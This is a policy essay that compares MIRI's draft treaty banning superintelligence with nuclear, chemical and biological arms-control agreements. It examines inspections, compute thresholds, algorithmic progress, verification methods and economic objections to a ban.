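Most of this equipment is used to monitor countries that have promised not to build nuclear weapons. The five nuclear powers that the NPT recognises, including the United States and China, let the IAEA inspect only the civilian sites they choose. A treaty on superintelligence would instead need to monitor the two strongest countries most closely. The nuclear agreements with Moscow show that the United States will accept foreign inspectors at military bases if its rival does the same. China has never signed a comparable agreement. The best evidence that both the United States and China might accept compulsory inspections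 is the CWC, under which inspectors routinely visit chemical plants in each country.

The draft also takes its challenge inspections from the CWC. Any CWC member can demand an inspection of any site in another member's territory, and it goes ahead unless three-quarters of the treaty organisation's executive council vote to stop it. On paper, this is one of the strongest inspection rights in any arms-control treaty. But no member has ever used it, and a 1998 American law lets the president refuse an inspection that might threaten national security.

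MIRI's version is stricter in some ways, since a country would have to open a suspected site within 24 hours. But an executive council, initially just the United States and China, would first have to approve the inspection unanimously, so either country could veto an inspection on its own soil. This veto makes the clause closer to the BWC's complaints procedure, which any permanent member of the Security Council can block, than to the CWC.

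An earlier version of the treaty did not have this flaw. *A Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, published on the website of the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* by MIRI's Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, proposes an agency modelled on the one that enforces the CWC. Its council would have 15 members, including the five permanent members of the Security Council, and a simple majority could order a challenge inspection. In the November draft, Scher and colleagues say that power over the agreement should reflect geopolitical reality and that a small council can act quickly. They also expect each of the two countries to check the other with its own spies and satellites. They are probably right that neither country would sign the earlier version, but the change removes the feature that made the CWC's clause worth copying.

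The drafters also found that neither the NPT nor the IAEA's rules protect people who report violations by their own governments, so they would require treaty members to protect such people and offer them asylum. The history of germ weapons supports this addition, because the outside world learned the size of the Soviet programme from a defector. A 1949 US law already allows the CIA to bring up to 100 defectors a year into the United States, along with their families.

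### Forbidding research

The precedents for restricting research are nearly all American. The most important is the Atomic Energy Act of 1946, which made information about nuclear weapons secret by default. Lawyers call such information "born secret", because it is classified from the moment anyone thinks of it, even someone who has never worked for the government.

Scher acknowledges that this rule may violate the constitutional right to free speech. In 1979 the US government sued to stop the magazine *The Progressive* from publishing an article about how a hydrogen bomb works. A district judge blocked publication, but the government dropped the case before a higher court could rule. Courts have left the law on cryptography almost as unclear. The government treated strong encryption as a weapon for export purposes until 1996, then largely gave up after lawsuits and pressure from industry.

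A bigger difficulty is that these laws restrict the spread of knowledge, whereas the draft would forbid people to create it. The Atomic Energy Act never stopped nuclear weapons research. American laboratories kept designing better bombs in secret, and the Soviet Union tested its first bomb three years after Congress passed the law. A system designed to hide research is an awkward model for a treaty under which the United States must show China that research has stopped.

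The International Science and Technology Center, founded in 1994, is a more useful example. It paid former Soviet weapons scientists to do peaceful work so that they would not sell their skills to another country. A halt to frontier AI research would leave several thousand highly paid people needing other work, and paying them might work better than threatening them. Scher and colleagues mention both options, and suggest in a footnote that governments might consider treating deliberate attempts to build a superintelligence as a crime against humanity.

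### Sanctions and force

Under Article XII, members could act against any country, whether or not it has signed, if they have credible evidence that it is trying to build superintelligence. They would normally begin with trade sanctions, visa bans and an appeal to the Security Council. As a last resort, they could sabotage computers, seize chips or bomb data centres. A country that attacked would have to state publicly what it was targeting and when it would stop, and could not use the threat as an excuse to take territory or overthrow a government.

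The notes cite Iraq and Iran as the two main cases of force. After the Gulf War of 1991, UN inspectors searched Iraq for banned weapons, and when Iraq obstructed them, the United States and Britain bombed it for four days in December 1998. The Security Council imposed sanctions on Iran, most of which were lifted after a deal in 2015. The United States and Israel reportedly used a computer program, Stuxnet, to destroy Iranian uranium centrifuges, and both countries bombed Iranian nuclear sites in June 2025.

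These cases show that governments will use force to stop a dangerous technology, but the results were mixed. After Israel bombed an Iraqi reactor in 1981, Iraq responded with a much larger secret weapons programme. UN inspectors left Iraq just before the bombing of 1998 and could not return for almost four years. Iran suspended cooperation with the IAEA after the strikes of 2025. Force can destroy a building but leave outsiders knowing less about what the country does next. If a data centre is weeks away from completing a forbidden training run, though, destroying it may buy valuable time.

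Neither Iraq nor Iran had nuclear weapons. North Korea built them while under threat and has faced only sanctions since its first test in 2006. Scher notes that all UN members are supposed to apply those sanctions and that many have broken them. Nobody seriously considered bombing the Soviet Union over its germ factories. The drafters' threat of force is least believable against the two countries most able to build a superintelligence, because both have nuclear weapons.

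To reduce the danger of war, the draft has members promise not to regard a measured attack as a provocation. The notes cite no precedent for this promise, and it is hard to imagine either government keeping it while foreign missiles were landing on its territory. The drafters defend including force by arguing that a threat stated openly in advance may never need to be carried out. They also argue, surely correctly, that states would reserve the right to attack regardless of any treaty's terms.

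### Leaving the treaty and lifting the ban

Most arms-control treaties let a member leave if "extraordinary events" have put its supreme interests at risk. The NPT requires three months' notice. North Korea gave notice in 1993, changed its mind, and left in 2003. Many governments don't recognise its departure, which probably explains why Scher and colleagues count 191 members while Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, counts 190.

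MIRI's draft uses the same words about extraordinary events, but a departing country would have to give a year's notice and, before leaving, surrender or disable its large chip clusters and the machines for making more chips. The drafters say this goes beyond anything they readily found in earlier treaties. Without these conditions, a country could sign, build up its chip industry under the treaty's protection, and leave. But a government that quits to build a superintelligence is unlikely to hand over its chips first. The draft's notes list stronger alternatives, such as switches that would let the United States and China permanently shut down each other's clusters.

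Finke compared the exit terms of nuclear, naval, biological and environmental agreements. None of those treaties specified conditions under which the whole agreement would end because it had achieved its purpose. A ban on superintelligence that lasts only until it is safe needs such conditions, but its supporters can find almost no models for them, although they can find plenty for the ban itself.

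Finke's own proposal would run for five years, during which a new organisation would work out conditions for relaxing the limits. If governments couldn't agree on the conditions, they could extend the agreement for two years or let it end, so a deadlock could free everyone to resume the race. MIRI's draft has no expiry date. Its restrictions would continue until the United States and China both agreed to loosen them, so either government could keep the ban going long after most scientists thought it unnecessary.

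### Other drafts

*An international treaty to implement a global compute cap for advanced artificial intelligence* (Miotti, 2023) proposed a much shorter treaty two years before MIRI's draft, drawing on the NPT and the CWC. Both drafts set the same ceiling of 10²⁴ FLOP. Miotti's forbids members to train, possess or use any system above it, so governments would have had to withdraw GPT-4 from its millions of users. MIRI's draft lets people keep the models they already have.

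Under Miotti's draft, members would declare their large stocks of chips, but on the hardest part, creating an enforcement agency and admitting outside investigators, they would only promise to negotiate "in good faith". A neighbouring article, on ending the AI arms race, closely follows the NPT clause in which the nuclear powers promised to negotiate in good faith about disarmament. More than half a century later, all five of those powers still have nuclear weapons, so this is probably the worst clause in the NPT to copy. The MIRI draft is clearly better because it spells out inspections from the start.

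In 2024 Miotti's campaign group, ControlAI, published *A Narrow Path*. It begins with laws and institutions that countries should adopt immediately, meant to prevent anyone from building a superintelligence for 20 years. International bodies would then keep rivalry between states from undoing those measures, and scientists would use the time to learn how to build powerful AI that people can control. MIRI's draft centres on a deal between the United States and China that would last for a period set by progress in safety rather than a fixed number of years.

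*Local detours on a narrow path* tests ControlAI's plan against Chinese politics and concludes that it would probably struggle there, because the plan makes unrealistic assumptions about how a one-party state works. The Soviet Union's record on germ weapons is a good reason to take this seriously, since its government was running the programme it had promised to forbid. In this respect, the nuclear and chemical treaties are better models than domestic regulation, because their inspectors don't work for the government they inspect.

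Some drafters would wait for evidence of danger before stopping AI development. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) reviews the proposals made since 2023 and recommends a "Conditional AI Safety Treaty". Governments would pause AI development when their AI safety institutes, which test advanced models, judged that the risks had become unacceptable. The ozone treaties offer some support for acting in stages. The Vienna Convention of 1985 committed governments only to studying the problem, and the Montreal Protocol added binding limits two years later. But Finke points out that the ozone layer was thinning slowly, while AI is advancing very fast. Scher and colleagues reject waiting because nobody can reliably tell in advance when a model will become dangerous.

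### How well did nuclear arms control work?

The first attempt at international control of nuclear weapons failed completely. In June 1946 the American financier Bernard Baruch presented a plan to the UN under which an international authority would own or manage every dangerous nuclear activity. The United States, then the only country with the bomb, would destroy its weapons once the system was working. Countries that broke the rules would face punishment, and no permanent member of the Security Council could veto it.

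The Soviet Union, which was already working on its own bomb, wanted a ban and the destruction of American bombs to come before controls, and it insisted on keeping its veto. Neither side trusted the other enough to make the first concession. A UN commission approved the plan at the end of the year by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining, but it could go no further without Soviet consent.

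The Baruch Plan is a closer parallel to a ban on superintelligence than any treaty that succeeded, because it was an attempt to stop an arms race near its beginning. MIRI's draft avoids both of the disputes that defeated it, since the United States and China would stop at the same time, with no finished weapon for either to destroy, and each would have a veto. The American lead is still a problem. Finke puts American models about seven months ahead of Chinese ones, and the drafters admit that the United States would lose its lead under their plan. Chinese leaders might also see a halt as a way to keep their country in second place, as Stalin probably saw Baruch's plan.

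In *As States Charge Towards Superintelligence*, Guerreschi suggests trying Baruch's idea again for AI, this time through an open assembly of governments in which no great power could block a deal. Such an assembly could produce a treaty, but the United States and China could stay out of it, as the nuclear powers have stayed out of the 2017 treaty banning nuclear weapons.

The later, more modest agreements did better. President Kennedy feared in 1963 that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons in the 1970s, and today nine do. The world's stock of warheads has fallen from about 70,000 in the mid-1980s to roughly 12,000. South Africa dismantled six bombs and then joined the NPT. Treaties are only part of the reason, because many countries did without the bomb when the United States or the Soviet Union protected them, and the largest cuts came as the Cold War ended. But the NPT gave countries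 some assurance that their neighbours were not secretly building weapons, and without it more of them would probably have started building their own.

The agreements between Washington and Moscow, which gave MIRI many of its most detailed clauses, have not lasted well.

| Agreement | What MIRI's draft takes from it | What happened to it |
|---|---|---|
| Washington Naval Treaty, 1922 | Limits below existing levels, inventories | Ended in 1936 after Japan gave notice |
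| NPT, 1968 | Preamble, statement of purpose | In force; North Korea left in 2003 |
| Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, 1972 | Promise not to interfere with spy satellites | United States withdrew in 2002 |
| Threshold Test Ban Treaty, 1974 | Numerical ceiling | In force since 1990 |
| INF Treaty, 1987 | Monitoring at factories | United States withdrew in 2019, accusing Russia of cheating |
| START I, 1991 | Site data, inspections | Expired in 2009 |
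| CWC, 1993 | Challenge inspections, settling disputes | In force |
| New START, 2010 | Further precedent for leaving satellites alone | Expired in February 2026 |

New START limited the United States and Russia to 1,550 deployed long-range warheads each. Inspections stopped during the COVID-19 pandemic and never resumed, and Russia suspended its participation in 2023. In September 2025 President Putin offered to respect the limits for another year if the United States did too. The treaty expired in February 2026 with no successor, leaving the two largest nuclear arsenals without a binding limit. President Trump called for a new and better agreement instead of an extension.

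These treaties were not failures just because they ended. START I ran for its full term, and inspectors watched the destruction of thousands of missiles and bombers. But the treaties depended on good relations between two governments, and they ended within a few years once relations soured. Scher and colleagues want an agreement that also depends on two rival governments and might last for decades. The NPT and the CWC have been more durable, perhaps because a country that leaves either one offends nearly the whole world, not just one rival.

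### From limits to a total ban

Nuclear treaties mostly limited weapons that the great powers kept, which made cheating less dangerous. If Russia had hidden 50 warheads while New START was in force, the United States would still have had more than enough to deter an attack. Inspectors therefore only had to detect cheating large enough to matter. In a world with no nuclear weapons, 50 hidden warheads could let one country dominate the rest. Inspections would have to be far more thorough, and this is one reason nuclear powers give for never disarming completely.

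A ban on superintelligence would allow no projects from the outset, and a single hidden one could be decisive. The ban would need to work better than any nuclear treaty has, and its members would lack the reassurance that nuclear powers get from keeping some weapons. Violations would be simpler to establish, though, because inspectors could prove one by finding a forbidden training run, without having to count anything.

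The Chemical Weapons Convention is the best test of a total ban with inspectors. Its members destroyed the stockpiles they had declared, and the United States destroyed the last of its own in 2023. But Syria joined in 2013, handed over about 1,300 tonnes of chemicals, and was using sarin again by 2017, according to international investigators. Britain blamed Russia, which had declared all its stocks destroyed, for a nerve-agent attack in Salisbury in 2018. The treaty still made the world safer, because a small hidden stock can kill far fewer people than the arsenals of the Cold War. A superintelligence ban would lack this advantage, because a small hidden project would be no safer than a large one if it succeeded.

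The nuclear record is more encouraging for people who want to slow AI down without banning anything. Axios' *First look* (2026) reported in July on a plan for a "verified slowdown" agreed between the United States and China. Companies in several countries would approach superintelligence gradually, over perhaps a decade instead of a single year. Such a deal would limit AI development without forbidding it, much as the START treaties cut nuclear arsenals without abolishing them, and it could work despite some cheating. But it would lead to superintelligence whether or not the world had met MIRI's conditions for lifting a ban.

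## Could a ban on superintelligence be verified?

Under START I, inspectors counted missiles, which are large and hard to move unseen. An AI model is a file that fits on a hard drive, and the idea for training a better one may fit on a few pages. A critic can therefore argue that a ban on superintelligence would resemble the BWC much more than START I, because each government would promise to stop, none could check on the others, and the honest ones would fall behind. Governments can break such promises, as the Soviet Union did with its secret germ weapons programme.

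Verification is harder because the same equipment can serve permitted and forbidden purposes. A tank can grow a vaccine or a weapon, and chips that answer customers' questions one day can help train a new model the next. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, think that verification is achievable but concede most of these difficulties. They point out that one can know where a data centre is without knowing what it does. Testing the products a company sells also reveals nothing about the models it keeps to itself.

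### Counting chips instead of software

Supporters of a ban reply that inspectors can monitor the hardware. Training a leading model takes thousands of specialised chips running for months, and Aguirre has compared these chips to enriched uranium. Baker and colleagues considered tracking other inputs to AI but found them less suitable, because electricity has too many other uses, and data and algorithms take up so little space that finding them would require very intrusive searches.

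Few companies can make AI chips. Scher and colleagues report that Nvidia designs the vast majority of them and that TSMC, a Taiwanese manufacturer, makes around 90% of the most advanced processors inside them. Two or three companies dominate production of the specialised memory the chips need, and only ASML, a Dutch company, makes the machines that print the finest circuits. Inspectors could track new chips from these factories to data centres. But China is building its own supply chain, so production may not stay this concentrated.

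Most governments don't recognise Taiwan as a state, so it could not easily join a treaty. Scher and colleagues found a helpful nuclear precedent. Taiwan isn't a recognised member of the NPT, but it lets the IAEA inspect its nuclear sites under an agreement that also includes the United States.

Chips are easier to control than uranium in one respect. They become obsolete within a few years, so a country that could not buy new ones would gradually fall behind, whereas plutonium stays usable for thousands of years. But chips emit no radiation for a detector to pick up, and companies have already installed millions of them around the world.

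The biggest difference between nuclear weapons and AI is that physics sets a minimum amount of material for a bomb, while the computation needed for a given AI capability falls every year. The IAEA treats eight kilograms of plutonium as enough for one bomb, and no discovery will bring that down to eighty grams.

### MIRI's limits

MIRI's draft agreement would ban training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP. It would also ban using more than 10²³ FLOP to train existing models further, since anyone can download many of these models and nobody could recall them. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP would be supervised. Developers would have to show inspectors all their code and data beforehand, use only techniques on an approved list, and get written permission from American and Chinese inspectors at the site. Runs below 10²² FLOP would be unrestricted.

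Scher and colleagues set the limit on undeclared clusters at 16 H100 chips partly by calculating how long such a cluster would take to reach each threshold. An H100 can perform about 2 × 10¹⁵ operations a second at the low numerical precision they assume. They also assume that a developer gets half of this in practice, so 16 chips together would perform just under 1.6 × 10¹⁶ operations a second.

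- To reach 10²² FLOP, the cluster needs about 630,000 seconds, or 7.3 days.
- To reach 10²⁴ FLOP, it needs a hundred times as long, or 2 years.

Someone with 16 undeclared chips could therefore complete a week of training that inspectors should have supervised, but would have to run the chips continuously for two years to reach the main limit, which Scher and colleagues call "somewhat impractical".

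A serious attempt to cheat would use more chips. The table below shows the drafters' rough views on how easily governments could find clusters of various sizes, and how long each cluster would take at the same speed per chip. The last column uses 10²⁶ FLOP because Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, writes that most of the Claude models released in 2026 took less than that. Kaplan is chief science officer of Anthropic, which develops Claude.

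| Chips in the cluster (H100s) | Could governments find it? | Time to 10²⁴ FLOP | Time to 10²⁶ FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | Easily | 3 hours | 12 days |
| 10,000 | Probably quite easily | 28 hours | 4 months |
| 1,000 | Unclear | 12 days | 3 years |
| 100 | Perhaps only with difficulty | 4 months | 32 years |
| 16 | With difficulty | 2 years | 200 years |

A hidden cluster of 1,000 chips could train a model above the ban's limit of 10²⁴ FLOP in under two weeks, and the drafters aren't sure that anyone would find it. Such a violation wouldn't necessarily be dangerous, because the limit is deliberately cautious. By mid-2025 companies had trained between 50 and 100 models above it, none of them a superintelligence. To match the largest recent models, a violator would need to run those chips for several years or use a cluster big enough to attract attention.

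A cheat could also divide the work between many small sites. Ten clusters of 16 chips could reach 10²⁴ FLOP in about ten weeks if they worked together perfectly. In practice they would lose time exchanging data over slow connections, but engineers are getting better at reducing this delay. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) lists training across distant sites among the main obstacles to verification. MIRI's draft treats chips that work together as one cluster wherever they are, and restricts research on such training. Inspectors would still have to discover that the sites were connected.

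### When the same computation buys more

Researchers keep finding ways to reach a given capability with less computation, which is called algorithmic progress. Scher and colleagues use an estimate that the computation required falls threefold each year. This is near the fast end of the range in the *International AI Safety Report* (2025), a review of the science for policymakers, which gives a tenfold fall every two to five years in fields such as language and image recognition. A newer paper, *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025), combines the results of many AI tests on a single scale and estimates a fall of about sixfold a year.

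Suppose a capability takes 10²⁴ FLOP today. If the requirement falls by a factor of *r* each year, it will reach 10²² FLOP after log 100 ÷ log *r* years, which is about 4.2 years if *r* is 3 and 2.6 years if *r* is 6. Work that would take 16 undeclared chips two years today would then take them a week.

Governments could respond by lowering the limit on undeclared clusters at the same rate. But a 16-chip limit would fall below a single H100 after two and a half years at the threefold rate, or about 19 months at the sixfold rate. MIRI estimates that an H100 has three to ten times the capacity of most home computers, so at the slower rate the limit would fall to their level a year or two later. Scher and colleagues doubt that anyone could monitor home computers and think it would be wrong to try.

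The limits are already less restrictive than when they were drafted. The drafters based them on the algorithms of mid-2025, and MIRI's summary of May 2026 leaves them unchanged. If efficiency has improved threefold a year since then, a training run at the ceiling would now match one that used nearly 5 × 10²⁴ FLOP in mid-2025, which is about what OpenAI used to train gpt-oss-120B, a capable model that anyone can download. MIRI's *Considerations for setting the FLOP thresholds in our example international AI agreement* lists such progress before the agreement takes effect as one reason for setting the thresholds low.

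Kaplan's account weakens the case for a ban that limits only computation. He writes that recent gains in what models can do have come mostly from better algorithms. He also says that outsiders have usually overestimated how much computation Anthropic's models took, which suggests that a foreign government could not infer the size of a training run from the quality of the resulting model. Even so, he calls computing power "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research. That is compatible with his claim about algorithms if researchers need many chips to discover and test better ones, in which case taking away the chips would slow algorithmic progress too.

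Progress may also be faster than past rates suggest, because AI now helps with the research. The most detailed outside study of this so far is *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) by METR, a non-profit that evaluates advanced AI. METR estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as in the past, according to *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026). METR would not have been surprised by anything from 1.3 to 3 times. If efficiency gains across the whole field came twice as fast, the hundredfold fall would take 2.1 years instead of 4.2. But METR's figure is for AI progress in general, so it doesn't translate directly into gains in efficiency.

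These calculations may be too pessimistic, because many new methods help large training runs much more than small ones. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, illustrates this with invented numbers: one technique makes a run of 10²⁰ FLOP only 1.1 times more efficient but a run of 10²⁵ FLOP four times more efficient. Davidson thinks this effect matters little for the paper's own question, which is whether AI research could speed itself up. It may matter more for a ban, because estimates of algorithmic progress that come from the largest models would exaggerate what a cheat could do with a few hidden chips.

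Another possible remedy is to limit a measure that is closer to capability than computation is. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, has proposed that companies agree on limits based partly on "pretraining loss", which measures how well a model predicts text after the first stage of training. Better algorithms lower the loss, so such a limit would account for them. Kaplan welcomes the idea but says the measure leaves out reinforcement learning, the later stage in which models learn to write code and solve scientific problems. It is also of little use against secret projects, because inspectors can measure the loss only of models they know about.

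### Policing research

Scher and colleagues worry more about sudden jumps than about steady progress, which would give governments some warning. They cite an estimate that the transformer, the design behind today's language models, alone cut the computation needed about sevenfold, equal to nearly two years of ordinary progress. An entirely new approach to AI might need far fewer chips than current methods.

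They therefore restrict research as well as computation, though they admit that restricting research is normally a bad idea. Their draft covers research on more efficient training of general-purpose models, training across distant sites, and better AI chips. Officials would prohibit each kind of research or permit it under monitoring. Researchers could freely develop AI for particular uses, such as medical diagnosis or self-driving cars, as long as the work didn't advance general abilities.

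Checking compliance would be difficult. The draft suggests interviewing researchers, tracking where they work, and placing American and Chinese auditors in organisations whose work is hard to distinguish from prohibited work. Scher and colleagues estimate that the leading AI companies employ about 5,000 technical staff, of whom a few hundred may be essential. Intelligence agencies could plausibly watch that many people. But about 70,000 people attend the main AI conferences, and millions know the basics. The drafters think a large secret project would probably be discovered, but acknowledge that a few researchers with ordinary computers might escape notice.

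Verifying a ban on superintelligence research would be much more like verifying the Biological Weapons Convention than verifying nuclear limits. An inspector at a nuclear plant can compare the amounts of uranium going in and coming out, but one who interviews a computer scientist has to judge what the research is for. American officials have the same difficulty telling some of Iran's medical research from weapons work. A method that makes a medical model cheaper to train might do the same for a general one. The inspector would also depend heavily on people who choose to talk, which is how outsiders learned about Biopreparat, the Soviet bioweapons program.

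AI research may still be easier to police than biology. New training methods need testing, and if Davidson is right about scale, researchers who can run only small tests will overlook or undervalue some of the best ones. The approved list of techniques would also help, because an unfamiliar method in a monitored training run would give inspectors evidence that somebody had done forbidden research.

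But the draft depends on an assumption that is probably no longer true. Scher and colleagues wrote that, as of August 2025, existing models did not obviously seem able to contribute much to creating superintelligence. Inspectors could therefore concentrate on training and worry less about how people used finished models. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* estimates that Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August 2026, under human supervision, up from less than 1% in February. The estimate relies on ratings by Anthropic's own models, so it may be fairly inaccurate.

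Even if the true figure is much lower, it creates two problems for MIRI's plan. Tracking a few thousand scientists is less useful if AI can do part of their work. And because the draft lets people keep using existing models, inspectors would need to know what people were using them for. Scher and colleagues consider this much harder than detecting a new training run, and it would also mean monitoring a lot of private and commercial activity.

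### Which checks are ready?

Scher and Thiergart, who reviewed possible verification methods for MIRI, found that the great majority would need years of research before use. The main exception is physical inspection. Inspectors could visit known data centres, count the chips and install cameras straight away if governments let them in. Scher and Thiergart are hopeful because such access can often make up for missing technology.

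One of Scher and Thiergart's more promising ideas relies on the fact that chips training a model together have to exchange enormous amounts of data, while chips running one mostly send out text. Inspectors could let a group of 128 chips communicate freely with one another but give the group only a slow connection to the outside. The group could then serve customers but not usefully join a large training run elsewhere. Scher and Thiergart think this would take only minor changes to existing equipment. But it would not be enough to enforce MIRI's ceiling, because 128 H100s could reach 10²⁴ FLOP by themselves in about three months.

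Baker and colleagues divide verification into four tasks. Inspectors must confirm that a data centre did the work its owner declared, that this work was legal, that the chips did nothing else, and that the country has no hidden data centres. A government that wants to cheat will choose whichever task the inspectors do worst, so excellent monitoring of known sites achieves little if the government can hide another one. The researchers describe six kinds of check, and each could in principle cover all four tasks.

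| Check | How it would work | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Security features inside chips | Chips keep a protected record of what they run | A capable state might tamper with them, and older chips may need replacing |
| Devices on the network | Equipment that both sides trust records the data passing between chips | The strongest versions need redesigned hardware |
| Sensors | Power meters and similar instruments show whether chips do more work than their owner declared | Engineers have yet to solve several technical problems |
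| Whistleblowers | Staff report violations | Depends on how many people know, and how loyal they are |
| Interviews | Inspectors question staff and look for inconsistencies | Staff may lie successfully |
| Intelligence agencies | Governments use spies, hacking and intercepted messages | Other countries find the evidence hard to confirm |

Governments could begin using the last three fairly soon. Baker and colleagues expect that a determined state could get round the first three until engineers make substantial progress. MIRI's drafters cite another group's 2024 estimate that developing secure features inside chips would take two to five years. In November 2025, they knew of no significant progress since that estimate. Scher and Thiergart are more optimistic about a separate secure processor that monitors an existing chip. They think engineers could design and test one version in under two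 years, then fit it to chips already in use.

Baker and colleagues also designed these checks for projects that use thousands of chips for several months, a larger scale than the one MIRI wants to control. At the speed MIRI assumes, 2,000 H100s running for three months would perform about 1.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP, 15 times the ceiling in MIRI's draft treaty. Some of the checks might work for smaller projects, but the researchers warn that small violations can fall within the margin of error. Their findings support a treaty that limits only the largest projects more strongly than they support MIRI's.

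Harack (2025), in *Verification for International AI Governance*, also concludes that states could verify some agreements on AI, and that early spending on research would make verification cheaper and less likely to expose their secrets. Harack expects detailed rules for mobile devices that use AI, especially weapons, to face severe political difficulty. A superintelligence ban would mostly avoid that problem, because the largest training runs happen in data centres.

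Several proposals from 2026 focus on AI companies. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026) suggests that each company regularly disclose how it divides its chips among serving customers, improving its models and other work, and that an independent auditor check the figures. Companies would then shift chips away from improving their models. Larsen and Dean roughly estimate that a 15% cap on that use, starting in January 2027, would delay an "intelligence explosion", in which AI rapidly improves itself, by a year. They don't expect this to be enough, and want governments to use the year to agree on something more durable.

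Anthropic has published figures on its own chip use and says it will let outside evaluators work inside the company. Such arrangements would give auditors useful practice, but they are a weak test of verification. A company that volunteers for an audit wants to be believed, while treaty inspectors would have to deal with governments that might be hiding something.

METR's study also illustrates a conflict between verification and secrecy. Anthropic showed METR a great deal, but it removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative from the published report because it didn't want to help other developers catch up. A treaty would require the United States and China to show each other's inspectors similar evidence, and each country might learn from it how to build better models.

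Baker and colleagues propose to solve this with secure computers that both sides have examined. The inspected country would load its model and data, the inspectors would load their tests, and the computer would output only a short answer such as "pass" or "fail". Britain's AI Security Institute has tried a version of this with Anthropic. But the existing technology probably isn't secure enough to resist a hostile state.

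### How much cheating could a ban survive?

The BWC survived Biopreparat partly because the Soviet Union never used the weapons in war and the United States still had its nuclear deterrent. If advocates are right that one successful secret project could kill everyone, the inspectors of a superintelligence ban would have to catch nearly every such project before it succeeded.

No inspection system can offer certainty. Baker and colleagues mention that a government might accept 90% confidence in another country's compliance. If inspectors stop nine out of ten serious attempts to build a superintelligence, and there are ten attempts over the life of the ban, the chance that at least one gets past them is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or 65%. If they stop 99 out of 100, the chance is still almost 10%.

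Using several checks at once would improve these odds considerably. If two independent checks each miss one attempt in ten, together they miss only one in a hundred. But real checks are not fully independent, because the same government action can weaken several of them. A government that can frighten its scientists into silence weakens both whistleblowing and interviews, and one that runs the project on a military base also makes spying harder.

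However, someone could break MIRI's limits without building a superintelligence. A hidden cluster of 1,000 H100s could perform about 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP in a year. That is 30 times the ceiling but roughly the compute used to train GPT-4, which people have used since 2023 without catastrophe. Because the ceiling is so low, the ban could probably survive at first if inspectors missed some cheating. Advocates who say that a breach could be fatal should distinguish between breaking the limits and completing a superintelligence.

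Algorithmic progress would gradually use up this margin. Suppose that a superintelligence would take 10²⁸ FLOP with today's methods, though nobody knows the real figure or whether today's methods could produce one at all. If the requirement fell threefold a year, then after a little over five years the hidden cluster would be able to build one within a year. If it fell sixfold a year, the cluster would reach that point in just over three years. Research restrictions that halved the rate of progress would double both periods. To last for decades, a ban would have to slow research far more than that, so it would depend heavily on research restrictions, which inspectors would find the hardest rules to enforce.

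Baker and colleagues think that controlling computation probably cannot keep a particular capability out of reach indefinitely. They would use verification to watch the most advanced models and give society time to prepare defences before others catch up. If preparing those defences took longer than expected, governments could limit chip production and perhaps the most expensive experiments on algorithms.

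Scher and colleagues don't believe any defence would work reliably against superintelligence, so they see the extra time as useful mainly for learning how to build superintelligence safely. They accept that their agreement might fail before anyone has learned this. World leaders might then have to weigh the risk that a secret project would succeed against the risk of ending the agreement and building superintelligence themselves.

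## Does the economic and military value of AI defeat the comparison?

Inspectors can enforce a ban on superintelligence only if governments want one, and many critics think none will. They argue that states gave up biological weapons when they had better weapons, and that few people ever wanted a human clone. AI already brings in a lot of money and might decide wars. If the critics are right, the earlier bans show only that people can refuse technologies they have little desire for.

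### The case that AI is too valuable to stop

The AI researcher Nora Belrose made this argument in *AI pause will likely backfire* (2023), written for an online debate about pausing AI. She wrote that any country could gain enormous economic and military benefits by refusing to sign a treaty, or by signing and cheating. She didn't think the ban on chemical weapons made a global pause more plausible, because artificial general intelligence would be almost by definition the most useful invention ever. She expected AI weapons to be far more valuable than chemical ones and probably more powerful than nuclear ones, so predicted a repeat of the race for the atomic bomb.

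Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025) generalize the objection, arguing in *The future of AI is already written* that attempts to prevent a technology will fail if it offers "quick, overwhelming economic or military advantages". They run Mechanize, a company that wants to automate the whole economy. Nuclear power was easy to restrict, they say, because coal and gas do the same job at a similar price. Nuclear weapons had no substitute, and many countries built them despite international efforts to stop their spread. Human cloning is an apparent counterexample, but they think it would take decades or even centuries to give a country any advantage, and it has been feasible for only about one generation.

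Nuclear weapons fit this rule less well than the essay suggests. Nine states have them, but dozens started or considered a programme, and rich countries such as Germany and Japan have not built them. The essay's other examples are printing, British industrial machinery and encryption software, whose designs people could copy or smuggle. A chip factory is much harder to smuggle than those designs, though a finished AI model is not.

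Barnett and colleagues also concede that governments may be able to delay a technology. This concession is significant because MIRI's draft treaty is itself a delay, though a very long one. Two years earlier, in *The possibility of an indefinite AI pause*, Barnett (2023) had called such a pause "somewhat plausible" and warned that it would probably do more harm than good.

Other critics worry mainly about China. After the *Statement on Superintelligence* (October 2025), the American Enterprise Institute, a conservative think tank, said that stopping alone would "hand an enormous advantage to China". *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) reports that the institute pointed to Eddie Wu, chief executive of the Chinese company Alibaba, who had announced a plan to invest more than $53 billion in pursuit of superintelligence. MIRI's drafters largely agree with this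 objection to stopping alone. Scher and colleagues estimate that an American pause might last only about six months before the nearest Chinese company caught up, which is why they want a treaty.

Funding for AI has grown quickly. In 2023, AI Impacts' *What stops valuable technologies from being pursued?* put it at around $100 billion a year and cited Microsoft's recent $10 billion investment in OpenAI. Keep the Future Human's *Executive summary*, which introduces Aguirre's essay, gives a figure of hundreds of billions a year.

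Much of this money is still a bet by investors on what they expect AI to become. OpenAI, for example, has long spent more than it earns. A ban on superintelligence would take away part of what investors are paying for.

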